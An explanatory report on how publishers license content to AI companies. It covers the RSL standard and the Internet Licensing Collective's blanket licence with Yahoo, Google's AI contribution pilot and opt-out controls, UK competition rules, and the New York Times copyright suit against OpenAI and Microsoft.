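The federal bill would not require anyone to pay for an article. A crawler could give its name and purpose, receive a 402 response and leave, or its owner could buy the same text from a broker. But honest identification would let websites apply their prices to more crawlers and make it easier to trace a company that took an article without paying. The law would still be hard to enforce against operators that hide their identity well, especially those based abroad.

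The IAB's standards organisation, IAB Tech Lab, has been working since 2025 on common technical formats that would let publishers control AI crawlers and charge them per crawl or per query. With a shared format, an AI company could write its payment software once and use it with Cloudflare, TollBit and any other network that adopted the standard. Small AI companies would benefit most, because they can't afford to build a separate connection to every seller.

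Crawlers can ignore a technical standard, as robots.txt has shown. IAB Australia concluded in July 2026 that robots.txt is not a reliable control for live agents, according to PPC Land. Machine-readable licence terms have the same limitation. A willing buyer can read in them what to pay, but the publisher still has to block an unwilling one or take it to court.

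## The Internet Licensing Collective and its blanket licence

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a format for licence terms that crawlers can read. A nonprofit, the RSL Collective, developed alongside it to negotiate with AI companies for many publishers at once. The collective sells a blanket licence, which lets a buyer pay one fee to use the work of every member that accepts the deal, whereas in a marketplace such as Microsoft's the buyer chooses among publishers. On 12 November 2026, the collective renamed itself the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) and announced Yahoo as its first licensee.

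### Terms that crawlers can read

A publisher that uses RSL writes its terms in a file and gives the file's address in robots.txt, on a line that begins with "License". The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) requires crawlers to read these terms before they copy a page. The publisher can permit or prohibit training, inclusion in an AI system's index, and "AI input", which covers grounding and AI-written search summaries. Ordinary search results are a separate category. The publisher can also limit a permission to certain countries or types of user. It can ask for a single payment, a subscription, a fee per crawl, a fee each time its content contributes to an AI answer, or just a credit with a link.

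In plain words, a newspaper's terms might read:

> Search engines may index our articles and link to them. AI companies may use the articles to answer questions if they pay each time an article contributes to an answer. Nobody may train a model on them.

If one term permits a use and another prohibits it, the prohibition applies. A rule for one part of a website overrides a rule for the whole site, so the newspaper could allow grounding in general but prohibit it for its investigations. The licence is free if the newspaper leaves out the payment term. The newspaper can also require AI companies to report how they use its articles, and a company that can't supply the reports has no licence.

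RSL separates search from AI input, so it would give publishers the choice Penske Media wants from Google, but only if Google followed RSL's terms.

A publisher can also refer to a licence that many websites share. An AI company that accepts the shared licence gains access to every page whose terms refer to it. The RSL Collective's *Collective License* supplies the one line that a blogger could add to robots.txt to offer a website on the collective's terms. The licence covers training and provides for royalties whenever an AI application uses the content to generate a result. Royalties per use would be hard to pay for training alone, because nobody can count the uses.

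More than 1,500 media organisations, brands and technology companies had endorsed RSL by December 2025, according to the RSL Technical Steering Committee's *RSL AI Licensing 1.0 Now an Official Industry Standard with New Capabilities* (2025), but far fewer seem to use it. *RSL — License*, a count by the news industry standards body IPTC, found the licence line in the robots.txt files of only two of 502 publishers, Bild and The Guardian. The count leaves out publishers that attach their terms in other ways, such as in the code of each page. Even so, it suggests that a publisher's endorsement of RSL is a poor guide to whether it has set any terms.

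Cloudflare is among the supporters. Its customers request payment more than a billion times a day by sending "402 Payment Required" responses, though this figure does not count actual payments. Cloudflare wants to let customers include an RSL licence in these responses, so that a crawler would receive the terms when a website refused it a page.

### One fee for Yahoo Scout

Doug Leeds and Eckart Walther launched the collective in September 2025. Leeds used to run IAC Publishing and the search engine Ask.com, and Walther co-created RSS, a format that websites use to distribute their latest articles. More than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms had joined by November 2026, according to Schwartz (2026) in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*. Membership is free, and members include Reddit, Ziff Davis and People Inc.

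Yahoo pays for Scout's access to content. Leeds told Digiday's Sara Guaglione that the fee depends on "demand-side revenue", which presumably means what Yahoo earns from Scout's users or advertisers. He declined to give the amount.

If Scout earned $10 million in a year and the fee was 10% of that, Yahoo would pay $1 million. The collective limits its running costs to 10% (久遠, 2026, *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー*), so publishers would share at least $900,000, or $300 each if it were divided equally among 3,000 members.

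Leeds also said that "as the revenue scales, the percentage scales", which suggests that the percentage rises as a product grows. A start-up with sales of $100,000 might pay 5%, or $5,000, for the same content as Yahoo. A flat fee set with OpenAI in mind would be too high to offer a start-up that price. The disadvantage for publishers is that they share the buyer's commercial risk. They would earn almost nothing if Scout answered a billion questions but made almost no money. Yahoo pays per thousand uses when it buys through Microsoft's marketplace, regardless of what Scout earns.

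Yahoo is not an independent test of demand here either. It backed the collective from the start, according to the RSL Collective's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025), one of its employees helped edit the RSL specification, and the collective represents it as a publisher. It is unclear whether Scout's use of Yahoo's articles counts when the collective divides the fee. If it does, and Yahoo's articles made up 40% of the total, $360,000 of the hypothetical $900,000 would go back to Yahoo.

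### Dividing the pool

Leeds said the collective had worked out the rules for dividing the money with its publishers. The rules take account of how much content an AI product uses, whether it retrieves, displays or grounds an answer in the content, and whether it credits the source. In an example Deck quotes, a publisher might receive less for an article that an AI product uses to check a fact than the Associated Press would for detailed election results displayed under its name.

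These rules amount to a formula:

> **Publisher's payment = pool × (publisher's weighted uses ÷ all members' weighted uses)**

To find a publisher's weighted uses, the collective would multiply each use by a weight for its type and add up the results. It has not published the weights. Suppose a use counts as 1 if Scout only retrieves the article, 3 if it uses the article for grounding, and 10 if it displays the article with a credit, with each use counted once at the highest level it reaches. A newspaper with 100,000 uses of the first type, 50,000 of the second and 10,000 of the third would have 100,000 + 150,000 + 100,000 = 350,000 weighted uses. If all members together had 70 million, the newspaper would receive 0.5% of the pool, or $4,500.

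The newspaper's income therefore depends on everyone else's articles as well as its own. If a large discussion forum joined and added 30 million weighted uses, the newspaper's payment would fall to $3,150, even though Scout used its articles as often as before. The pool would have to grow by 43% to make up the difference. That could happen if the forum's posts made Scout more popular or allowed the collective to charge more.

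The choice of weights could matter even more. For example, a $900,000 pool might have only two members, a forum and a news agency. Scout uses the forum's posts 10 million times without credit and displays the agency's reports one million times with credit. If an uncredited use counts as 1 and a credited display as 10, each member receives $450,000. If a credited display counts as 5 instead, the forum receives $600,000 and the agency $300,000. Reddit and the news publishers in the collective would have good reason to disagree about the weights.

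A pool has a clear advantage for publishers over a scheme that charges per use, where a buyer saves money by reporting fewer uses. Yahoo pays the collective the same total however many uses it reports, so it gains nothing by undercounting, except perhaps when it counts uses of other publishers' content against uses of its own. It also has no financial reason to avoid a good source, because an extra use costs it nothing.

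Publishers could try to increase their share, for example by publishing thousands of cheap pages that match common questions. Each retrieval of those pages would take money from other members. High weights for credited displays would make this less profitable, since Scout is less likely to display a poor page than to retrieve one.

Schwartz reports that Leeds called the collective's system transparent and said that the internet did not need "another black-box payment experiment". Members may know the weights and the fee, but outsiders don't, so they can't judge whether the money is divided fairly.

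### How closely it resembles music licensing

The collective took its model from music. In the United States, ASCAP and BMI represent songwriters and music publishers. A radio station buys a blanket licence from each society instead of negotiating for every song it plays, and the societies divide the money among their members. Leeds told Digiday in 2025 that a blanket licence would similarly spare AI companies separate contracts.

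Fees based on revenue also have a long history in music, and Yahoo has disputed one before. In 2008, Yahoo, AOL and RealNetworks couldn't agree with ASCAP on a price for music on their websites. ASCAP wanted 3% of their US revenue after certain deductions, according to Garvey Shubert Barer's *Court Sets Online Companies ASCAP Royalty Rate* (2008). For Yahoo and AOL, ASCAP would have reduced the fee to reflect how much of their business used music. Loeb & Loeb's *United States v. American Society of Composers* (2008) explains that a federal court accepted a percentage of revenue as a reasonable structure. The amounts took longer to settle because the case went to an appeals court, where Judge Walker re-examined them in an opinion.

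The same problem could arise with Scout. If Yahoo puts Scout's answers on a page that also carries its email service and share prices, somebody has to decide how much of the page's advertising revenue counts as Scout's. Defining that revenue too narrowly would shrink the pool even if Yahoo reported every use honestly.

Music streaming is the closer comparison for dividing the money, and Leeds called the collective "kind of like Spotify". In the United States, the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) collects some of the royalties that streaming services owe for songs. Under the formula in The MLC's *Rates*, it starts with a total royalty pool and subtracts what the services pay for public performance, the right that ASCAP and BMI license. Sometimes a minimum payment per subscriber also applies. The MLC then divides the result by the number of plays. If $1 million remained for 250 million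 plays, each play would earn 0.4 cents.

The minimum per subscriber protects songwriters when a service charges its users very little. A similar minimum per user would protect publishers if Yahoo gave Scout away to attract people to its other products. There is no public sign that the Yahoo licence includes such a minimum.

Leeds thinks the comparison with Spotify fails because "a song is a song is a song", while online content varies much more. A streaming service can count every play the same way, but an AI system may take a single date from one article and most of its answer from another, so the collective needs weights.

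A legal difference probably matters more. A radio station knows that it needs permission to broadcast a song, whereas an AI company can argue that fair use lets it copy an article without a licence. ASCAP can also ask a court to set a fee when talks fail, but the collective can't. Weights can solve Leeds's problem, but they can't make a reluctant buyer negotiate.

### The 15% to 35% estimate

Mather Economics, an analytics firm for publishers, released a report on the day the collective launched. It estimated that collective licensing could pay publishers the equivalent of 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. Mather suggested that this market could be larger than US display advertising in three years. 久遠 describes the report as Mather's own analysis, and it is unclear whether anyone commissioned it. The timing was convenient for the collective, and a high estimate would suit the publishers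 that Mather works for.

Mather started from the annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, then applied an economic model based on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as developers train them on more data. One standard way to turn such a law into a share of revenue is to estimate how much more a company would earn with more data. If revenue grew by 19% each time the data doubled, data would account for about 25% of revenue, assuming each input earns what it adds. Growth of 11% per doubling would give a share of 15%, and growth of 27% would give 35%.

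Mather may have calculated this differently, but any such estimate depends on how much additional data is worth, which the U.S. Copyright Office treats as an open question. A small change in the assumed growth changes the result by billions of dollars.

The model also doesn't fit the licence, because scaling laws describe training, while Yahoo pays for articles that Scout uses in answers. An article about this morning's election result might add almost nothing in training but still be essential to an answer about the election. The estimate could therefore be too low for grounding as well as too high for training.

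The estimate is more likely to be too high than too low as a forecast of what AI companies will pay. Data as a whole may account for a quarter of a model's value, but much of that data comes from public-domain books, government websites and people who post for free. A developer can also leave out one newspaper without losing much, so each newspaper has little bargaining power, even if losing all of them would be a disaster for the developer. Collective bargaining is meant to solve this problem but works only if most publishers hold out together.

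Actual payments are far smaller than Mather's range of 15% to 35% of revenue implies. For every $10 billion in annual revenue, publishers would receive $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion. News Corp's reported deal with OpenAI averages $50 million a year, so publishers would need 30 to 70 deals of that size to receive as much. Even 15% is five times the share that ASCAP asked of Yahoo in 2008, although ASCAP's licence covered only one of the rights in a song.

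In April 2026, John Boyden, the collective's head of partnerships, called AI licensing a $100 billion opportunity for publishers (Veseling, 2026, *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news*). If he meant $100 billion a year, AI companies would need annual revenue of about $290 billion to pay it at Mather's highest share, and $670 billion at its lowest. Boyden also said that most publishers currently earn "effectively zero" from AI companies. Yahoo's undisclosed fee is the only payment the collective has announced, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have taken a licence.

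### Members can still sell on their own

Publishers can join the collective one month and leave the next. They can keep their existing contracts, sign new ones and choose which of the collective's licences to accept. Boyden told publishers to negotiate directly if they thought they could get a better deal.

This makes it easy to recruit members but weakens the collective in negotiations. Suppose 20 large publishers supply 60% of the articles that an AI company wants. The company could sign with those 20 and either do without the rest or offer the collective a low fee for them. The large publishers would do well, but the local newspapers that most need a collective would have less to sell. IAC's earlier coalition collapsed when its members' interests diverged. The collective has so far avoided this, partly by asking less of its members.

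Overlapping licences also make it harder to work out who owes what. People Inc. and USA Today belong to the collective and helped to design Microsoft's marketplace, and Yahoo buys from both. Gülen (2026) noted in *Microsoft unveils AI licensing hub to pay publishers for model training* that Microsoft did not say how its marketplace would work with RSL. If Scout used a People Inc. recipe that both licences covered, Yahoo might owe a per-use fee through Microsoft and nothing extra through the collective. Yahoo would then have a reason to count the recipe under the blanket licence. People Inc. could prevent this by declining the collective's licence with Yahoo, but the collective would lose a popular source.

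### Competition law

Members' freedom to sell separately has a legal benefit, because competitors who agree on a price risk breaking competition law, and nonprofit status doesn't protect them. The collective has said it wants to "establish fair market prices" and strengthen publishers' leverage over AI companies.

Music societies have faced this problem for decades. A New York court has overseen ASCAP under an antitrust settlement since 1941, which is why that court set Yahoo's fee. In 1979 the US Supreme Court declined to treat ASCAP's and BMI's blanket licences as automatically illegal price-fixing. It reasoned partly that a licence for millions of songs was a different product from the individual songs, and that songwriters could still license their own songs directly.

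In its defence, the collective can point out that no publisher could sell access to billions of pages by itself, and that every member remains free to make its own deals. Its legal position would be much weaker if members agreed to refuse separate offers, or jointly blocked every AI company that turned down the blanket licence. These measures would give the collective the most bargaining power, but they are also the most likely to attract a lawsuit. People Inc. decided on its own to block crawlers, which is different from a joint boycott.

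Some British publishers are cooperating more cautiously through SPUR, which is developing shared technical standards and a licensing framework. Its founders include the BBC, the Financial Times and The Guardian. According to the Reuters Institute, SPUR is not a collective. That should reduce the legal risk if each publisher still sets its own price, but small publishers would have to negotiate for themselves.

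### Buyers who decline to join

No AI company had complied with RSL by November 2025, when Leeds told Digiday that this didn't worry him. He thought the standard would make licensing cheaper and easier. Yahoo's licence a year later gives his view some support, but the difficulty of licensing was never the main obstacle for a company that can ignore the terms and copy articles for free.

Publishers can back up the terms by blocking unlicensed crawlers. The network companies Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly have agreed to use RSL to check whether a crawler has a licence, Boyden said. A small publisher would then not need to keep its own list of licensed companies, though this method has the same gaps as other blocks.

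Others want governments to require payment. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that even a well-run licensing market can't cover most of the content in training sets, because deals happen mainly between the largest developers and the largest rights holders. It proposes a collective payment system under EU law. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) supports statutory or collective licensing because smaller competitors will fall behind if only the richest AI companies can afford good data.

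A compulsory payment would solve the problem of unwilling buyers, and a fee based on revenue could keep the cost manageable for start-ups. But publishers might lose the right to refuse. If the law let any AI company use an article in return for a standard payment, a newspaper with an exclusive investigation could no longer withhold it or charge more. The loss would be much smaller for a blogger who currently earns nothing.

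Open Future's proposal covers training, so it would not replace a licence like Yahoo's. An AI company could pay a levy for the text it trains its model on and a separate fee for the articles it retrieves to answer questions.

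## Google's AI contribution pilot

In its AI contribution pilot, Google pays some publishers when it judges that their content "significantly" contributed to an answer in AI Overviews, the Gemini app or AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of Google search. Google hasn't explained to them how it determines the payments, whereas the Internet Licensing Collective divides Yahoo's fee by rules it worked out with its members.

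Davies and Guaglione (2026) described the pilot in September in Digiday's *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*. Google had been testing it for months by then. The name "AI contribution" had appeared in Google's support pages in April, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Testing AI Contribution Report* (2026).

Publishers join through Search Console, the free dashboard where website owners see how their pages perform in Google search. After accepting the terms there, a publisher gets a panel that shows one earnings figure for each month but not how Google calculated it. The publisher can leave at any time, but leaving only ends the payments. To keep its articles out of Google's answers, it has to change other settings.

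### Which contributions count

Google pays only for content that influences an answer while the model is generating it, according to the help text quoted in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026). It pays nothing for using a page to confirm a fact or adding a link to it after the answer has been generated.

For example, someone might ask Google what order to watch a long anime series in. A fan site's guide supplies the order, a streaming service's page confirms one release date, and a magazine's review appears as a link below the answer. Only the fan site would qualify for payment, even though the magazine gets the visible credit and perhaps a visit.

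Publishers therefore can't check their earnings against the new reports in Search Console, which count how often a site appears in AI features (Google, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026). The magazine's link could count as an appearance even though it earns the magazine nothing.

Google has not said how it tells a significant contribution from a minor one. It could generate an answer with and without a page and compare the two, but doing so for every answer would take a lot of computing power. The comparison would also treat some publishers unfairly. If three sites carry the same guide, removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so none would seem to have contributed, even though the answer needed at least one of them.

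### From under $1,000 to over $1 million

Davies and Guaglione learned that Google had approached at least dozens of publishers, well beyond the news business, and that the pilot appealed more to small and mid-sized publishers than to large ones. Two weeks later, The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reported that Google was paying roughly 100 publishers.

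Publishers' earnings from the pilot vary widely. One publisher that joined early makes more than $1 million a year. Another had collected about $50,000 to $60,000 in a few months and didn't consider it a significant part of its business. Several smaller sites had received less than $1,000 over several months. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* that sites on niche subjects with devoted readers, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more. Google may be paying for content it can't easily find elsewhere, or these sites may answer more of the questions people ask.

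For several small and mid-sized sites, the payments came to less than 0.1% of advertising revenue. Schwartz's headline wrongly applies this figure to the whole pilot. As Rijo points out, the publisher that received $1 million would need $1 billion in advertising revenue for that to be 0.1%, and The Information's sources said the money made up a larger share of its revenue than that.

At 0.1%, a website with $500,000 a year in advertising revenue would receive $500. If AI Overviews reduced that revenue by even 1%, the site would lose $5,000. Publishers will compare the two sums, even though they needn't match when the pilot pays for contributions to answers rather than for lost visits.

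The pilot probably costs Google little. If "a few months" means four, the publisher that earned $50,000 to $60,000 is making about $165,000 a year. If Google paid one publisher $1 million and 99 others $165,000 each, it would spend about $17 million a year, close to the fixed fee that OpenAI is thought to pay People Inc. alone. Most participants probably earn far less than $165,000, but a few more earning around $1 million would raise the total quickly.

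Participants told The Information that payments rise and fall from month to month for no stated reason. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* that Search Console makes the changes hard to follow. Some publishers still think the pilot is worth joining because it may help them learn what is valuable to Google's AI. Several larger publishers have declined, hoping Google will offer more if they stay out.

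### Google's separate deals with news companies

News companies that sign AI deals with Google usually do so under a different programme. In June 2026 Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, described the company's payments in *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*. He listed the contribution pilot, without naming it, as a collaboration "beyond news". He put the News AI pilot, which included more than 200 publications, under news partnerships.

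In the News AI pilot, Google pays publishers for wider rights to their content and for special ways of delivering it. Google has also tested new features with these partners, including audio briefings and AI-written overviews of articles on the partners' Google News pages, according to its *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*. The Guardian and The Washington Post were among the first partners. Google also uses real-time information from the Associated Press and other news organisations to improve answers in the Gemini app.

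CNN and Reach, which publishes the Daily Mirror, were the latest news companies to sign with Google as of mid-October 2026, Tobitt reported. The Brazilian newspaper Folha announced a Google deal shortly before it settled its lawsuit against OpenAI. These are bilateral deals for agreed rights and services, so a publisher can know what it is selling before it signs, whereas a publisher in the contribution pilot finds out what its content was worth when the monthly figure appears.

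Google also pays news publishers through two older programs. It pays more than 5,500 European publications for previews of their articles in search, including in AI answers, and more than 2,800 partners in 33 countries through Google News Showcase. A European newspaper could therefore receive money from Google for appearing in an AI Overview without being in either pilot.

The news deals may reduce publishers' control over their content. According to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training*, The Information reported in June that Google was asking partners in the overviews test for broad rights to use their content. The report relied on one unnamed source. Two weeks later, Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reported that publishers with the new deals can't opt out of having their content indexed for AI. A newspaper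 that signs a deal may therefore give up the right to opt out that British regulators had just secured for it.

### Refusing Google's AI and staying in search

Publishers depend on Google for search traffic more than they do on Microsoft or Amazon. Amazon has no general search engine, and few publishers get many readers from Microsoft's Bing. A newspaper that refuses to sell through Microsoft's marketplace loses some licensing income, but blocking Google means giving up search traffic, which is why People Inc. hasn't done it.

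Google already has publishers' articles when it offers to pay for them. Sellers normally get a price by threatening to withhold their goods, but publishers could make that threat only by leaving Google's search results. They have more bargaining power if they can refuse AI use and still appear in search. Google offers publishers several controls, each with a different scope.

| Control | What it withholds | Effect on ordinary search results |
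|---|---|---|
| noindex, a tag on the page | The page, from all of Google search | The page disappears |
| nosnippet, a tag on the page | The page's text, from AI Overviews and AI Mode | The link stays but loses its description |
| Google-Extended, an entry in robots.txt | Content for training future Gemini models and for grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex, Google's service for developers | None, according to Google |
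| Search generative AI control, a setting in Search Console | Links and content, from AI Overviews, AI Mode and similar search features | None, according to Google |

A publisher that wants to stay fully in search but refuse AI use needs both Google-Extended and the Search Console setting, because Google-Extended doesn't affect grounding in AI Overviews and the setting doesn't affect training. Google began testing the setting with some British website owners in June 2026 and plans to offer it worldwide later (Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*). Publishers that don't have it yet can keep their text out of AI Overviews only by accepting a poorer search listing or no listing at all.

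The setting can cover a whole site or one part of it. A newspaper could exclude its investigations and leave its recipes in if it registers the investigations section separately in Search Console. Exclusion usually takes a few days, according to Google's *Search generative AI control*. A publisher can't accept AI Overviews and refuse AI Mode, because one switch controls both.

If a newspaper uses the switch, Google can still write an AI Overview from other sites' pages and place it above the newspaper's ordinary link. The newspaper then loses its link inside the summary and any pilot earnings from that answer, while users satisfied with the summary still don't visit its site. Refusal will hurt Google only if the newspaper has something other sites lack, or if many publishers refuse at once.

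Some publishers, including the Daily Mail and the product-testing site Trusted Reviews, were waiting for click figures to see what they would lose by using Google's AI opt-out (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*). For example, if links in AI features bring a newspaper 5,000 visits a month, each worth 2 cents in advertising, it would lose $100 a month by opting out. It might regain some visits from people who can no longer read its findings in the summary. The newspaper can't work out how many from click figures alone, so it would have to test the opt-out on part of its site.

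### What regulators have required

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, required Google to provide the click data. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, a finding of substantial and entrenched market power that allows the regulator to set rules for the company's conduct. It imposed the first rules on 3 June 2026, and most of these took effect on 3 December.

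The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1)* requires Google to let publishers stop it from using content collected for search for AI training and grounding, both within search and in products such as Gemini. Google must not rank a publisher lower in search results for refusing, or get around a refusal by acquiring the same content from someone else, which would rule out buying a copy from a data broker. It has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers refuse page by page.

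The rule covers answers that Google shows to people in the UK. It defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so an American magazine should be able to keep its articles out of answers shown in the UK, but not those shown in the US. Google doesn't have to remove content from models already trained on it, according to the CMA's *Publisher CR Interpretative Notes*.

Google must also tell publishers how often their content appears in AI search features, how many people click on it and what share of appearances leads to a click. It can combine AI Overviews and AI Mode in these figures, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). Publishers had asked for a separate switch for each feature, partly to strengthen their negotiating position. A few respondents argued that finer controls would also help content marketplaces develop. In its final decision,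 *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA said it had not yet seen a convincing case for such controls.

The CMA has not required Google to pay for anything. It expects publishers to be in a stronger position to negotiate because they can refuse, and has said it will work on further measures if it needs them to ensure "a fair exchange of value". The CMA's definition of grounding also includes checking facts, so publishers can refuse that use, but Google does not pay for it in the pilot.

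The European Union has moved more slowly. The European Commission has been investigating whether Google pays publishers fairly for using their content in AI features, according to The Keyword's *Google tests AI-powered article overviews with publishers*. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have ordered Google to offer publishers an opt-out or pay them. In the United States, Penske Media is pursuing its complaint in court, also on competition grounds.

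### A fig leaf or an early test

Critics told Digiday that the pilot looked like a "legal fig leaf". Regulators in London and Brussels are asking whether publishers get a fair return, and the pilot lets Google answer that it pays them, at little cost and on its own terms. An executive at one participating publisher told The Information that Google seemed to be testing a deal in which it uses the content and decides what the content is worth.

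Google told Davies and Guaglione that the pilot is an early experiment in paying for good content, and that publishers also get visitors and tools from it. The first claim is plausible, since a company that only wanted something to show regulators would hardly need to pay one website more than $1 million a year. Google also has a reason to keep the formula secret, because publishers could otherwise mass-produce pages designed to earn money from it. The claim about visitors is weaker, because publishers complain that AI answers reduce their traffic.

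The timing doesn't show whether Google started the pilot in response to legal pressure. The pilot began less than a year before late September 2026, so it started around or after the time of Penske's lawsuit and the CMA's finding. But Google was also expanding its AI answers in that period and would have had commercial reasons to test payments. The pilot could also weaken Google's legal position, because paying for grounding helps show that a market for it exists, and US courts consider harm to such markets when they judge fair use.

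If Google showed each participant how many answers each of its pages shaped and what Google paid for them, publishers could see whether their earnings follow their contributions, and whether the $1 million publisher gets the same rate as everyone else or has a special deal. An independent auditor could check how Google identifies a significant contribution without publishing the method. Because a consistent rate can still be very low, Google would also have to disclose its total payments and its revenue from AI answers.

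The critics would have strong evidence if the contract required publishers to drop past claims or promise not to use the opt-out. They would also have a good case if Google raised payments mainly for publishers that had complained to regulators. Google's account would be more convincing if the contract let publishers keep their past claims and the opt-out, and if Google paid small sites at the same rate as large ones for similar contributions.

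## The New York Times against Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft wants AI companies to pay for articles through its marketplace, but it is arguing in court that it and OpenAI were free to use millions of articles without paying. The New York Times sued both companies in December 2023. By early December 2026, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan had not ruled on whether their copying was fair use. His decision could affect prices in every marketplace, because AI companies won't pay much for licenses they don't legally need.

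A start-up that wants an ADWEEK article can buy a licensed copy from SimpleFeed for 12 cents or a data broker's copy for about a tenth of a cent. If the law lets the start-up use the broker's copy, all it gets for the extra 11.9 cents is cleaner text and convenience. If it doesn't, the start-up could owe damages, which US courts can normally set between $750 and $150,000 for each work infringed if the owner registered the copyright in time. A 1% chance of paying the minimum is an expected cost of $7.50, more than 60 times SimpleFeed's price. Companies that buy from brokers presumably think their chance of being sued and losing is much lower than 1%.

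A win for the AI companies would mostly hurt publishers of open web pages, since publishers with effective paywalls could still withhold their articles.

### From one complaint to 10.8 million articles

The New York Times accused OpenAI and Microsoft of copying millions of its articles to build their AI products. It also complained that ChatGPT repeated or closely summarised its work and drew readers away from its website. Its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) says the newspaper spent months trying to negotiate an agreement with the two companies and had already let Google, Meta and Apple use its content in their news products.

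The main copyright claims survived a motion to dismiss, OPB reported in March 2025 (*Judge allows New York Times copyright case against OpenAI to go forward*). The next month, the courts combined a dozen similar cases under Stein, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). Book authors brought some of these cases. Besides the Times, the news plaintiffs are Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept, and the publishers of the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and several other papers.

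Together, the news plaintiffs claim rights in more than 10.8 million works. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' own experts found only 6.3 million of these in its training data, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). The publishers want damages for each article rather than for each newspaper issue. At the minimum of $750 per work, damages for 6.3 million articles would total $4.7 billion. If damages were instead awarded per issue, and each issue contained a hundred of these articles, the total would be $47 million.

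On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. They answered each other's arguments on 23 October, and on 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that he would decide whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027.

The Second Circuit, the appeals court above Stein's, issued its latest ruling on 4 December, reviving a lawsuit against OpenAI by the news site Raw Story (2026). A lower court had dismissed the suit in 2024 for lack of standing to sue. Raw Story's claim concerns the removal of copyright information from articles, so the decision doesn't settle whether training is fair use.

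### The four factors

The US Copyright Act gives judges four factors to weigh together when they decide whether copying is fair use:

- The purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges favour "transformative" uses, which add something new or serve a different purpose from the original.
- The nature of the copied work. Factual works get less protection than novels or songs.
- How much of the work was copied, compared with the whole.
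- The effect on the market for the work or on its value.

In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), OpenAI argues that publishers wrote their articles for human readers, while OpenAI used them to extract patterns of language and build a tool that generates new text. It relies on the Second Circuit's 2015 Google Books decision. Google had copied whole books to build a search engine that showed users only snippets, and the court found this to be fair use.

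The publishers reply that chatbots serve the same purpose as their articles, delivering news to readers. They also argue that the copying wasn't justified, because the defendants' experts admit that the models didn't need news articles to generalise, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying, or one in about 830,000 conversations. The search didn't count close paraphrases. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. ChatGPT users therefore rarely receive passages copied word for word, but at a hypothetical billion conversations a day, the same rate would produce about 1,200 of them daily.

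### "An astonishing theft"

On 17 September 2026, a brief in the case made some of the companies' internal documents public. In early 2023, Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, warned in a memo that millions of people would soon consider the "hoovering up" of their work to be "an astonishing theft". He also called it "the largest theft of labor in human history", Pachal reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied "ah nice" when a researcher described getting around the Times's paywall.

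These remarks are embarrassing, but a Microsoft scientist's opinion that something is theft doesn't make it infringement. Other evidence bears more directly on market harm. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote that the company's products "are largely substitutive, period". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that using chatbots "has substituted" for visiting the original sources. Microsoft's records show that people clicked through to several of the publishers' sites less often from Copilot than from ordinary Bing search, though the figures are blacked out in the court filings.

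Both companies had already told the court they caused no such harm. Avi Goldfarb, an economist working for OpenAI, compared individual users' visits to the publishers' websites and found that adopting ChatGPT made no difference. OpenAI added that the Times had more revenue and subscribers than before. Microsoft said there was "no evidence of market substitution", according to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026).

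Goldfarb's comparison is better evidence than the Times's growing revenue, because the Times might have grown even faster without ChatGPT. The publishers' experts criticised his work but, according to OpenAI, offered no measurement of their own to show that ChatGPT had reduced the publishers' traffic. Turley's and Nadella's statements can't replace such a measurement, because they don't include the number of visits the Times lost.

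Copyright law also doesn't protect a newspaper from every lost visit, so ChatGPT's output could be "substitutive" without infringing. If someone asks ChatGPT who won an election instead of opening the newspaper, the newspaper loses a reader, but nobody owns that fact. Copyright does protect the writing in a long restaurant review, which ChatGPT may replace if it closely follows the review's wording and structure.

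### The government's support for training

The Justice Department isn't a party to the case but can tell a court what the government thinks. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), dated 1 September, supports OpenAI's position on training. It argues that training is highly transformative and reveals nothing to the public, so it can't replace an article. It also warns that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford training licences, and that the fees would mostly benefit old media companies with large archives.

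The department limited its support to training. It conceded that an answer may not be transformative if the model "reconstructs and disseminates an original copyrighted work". It also noted that even if training is fair use, publishers could still sell access to real-time, paywalled and other specialised content, which is close to what Microsoft's marketplace sells.

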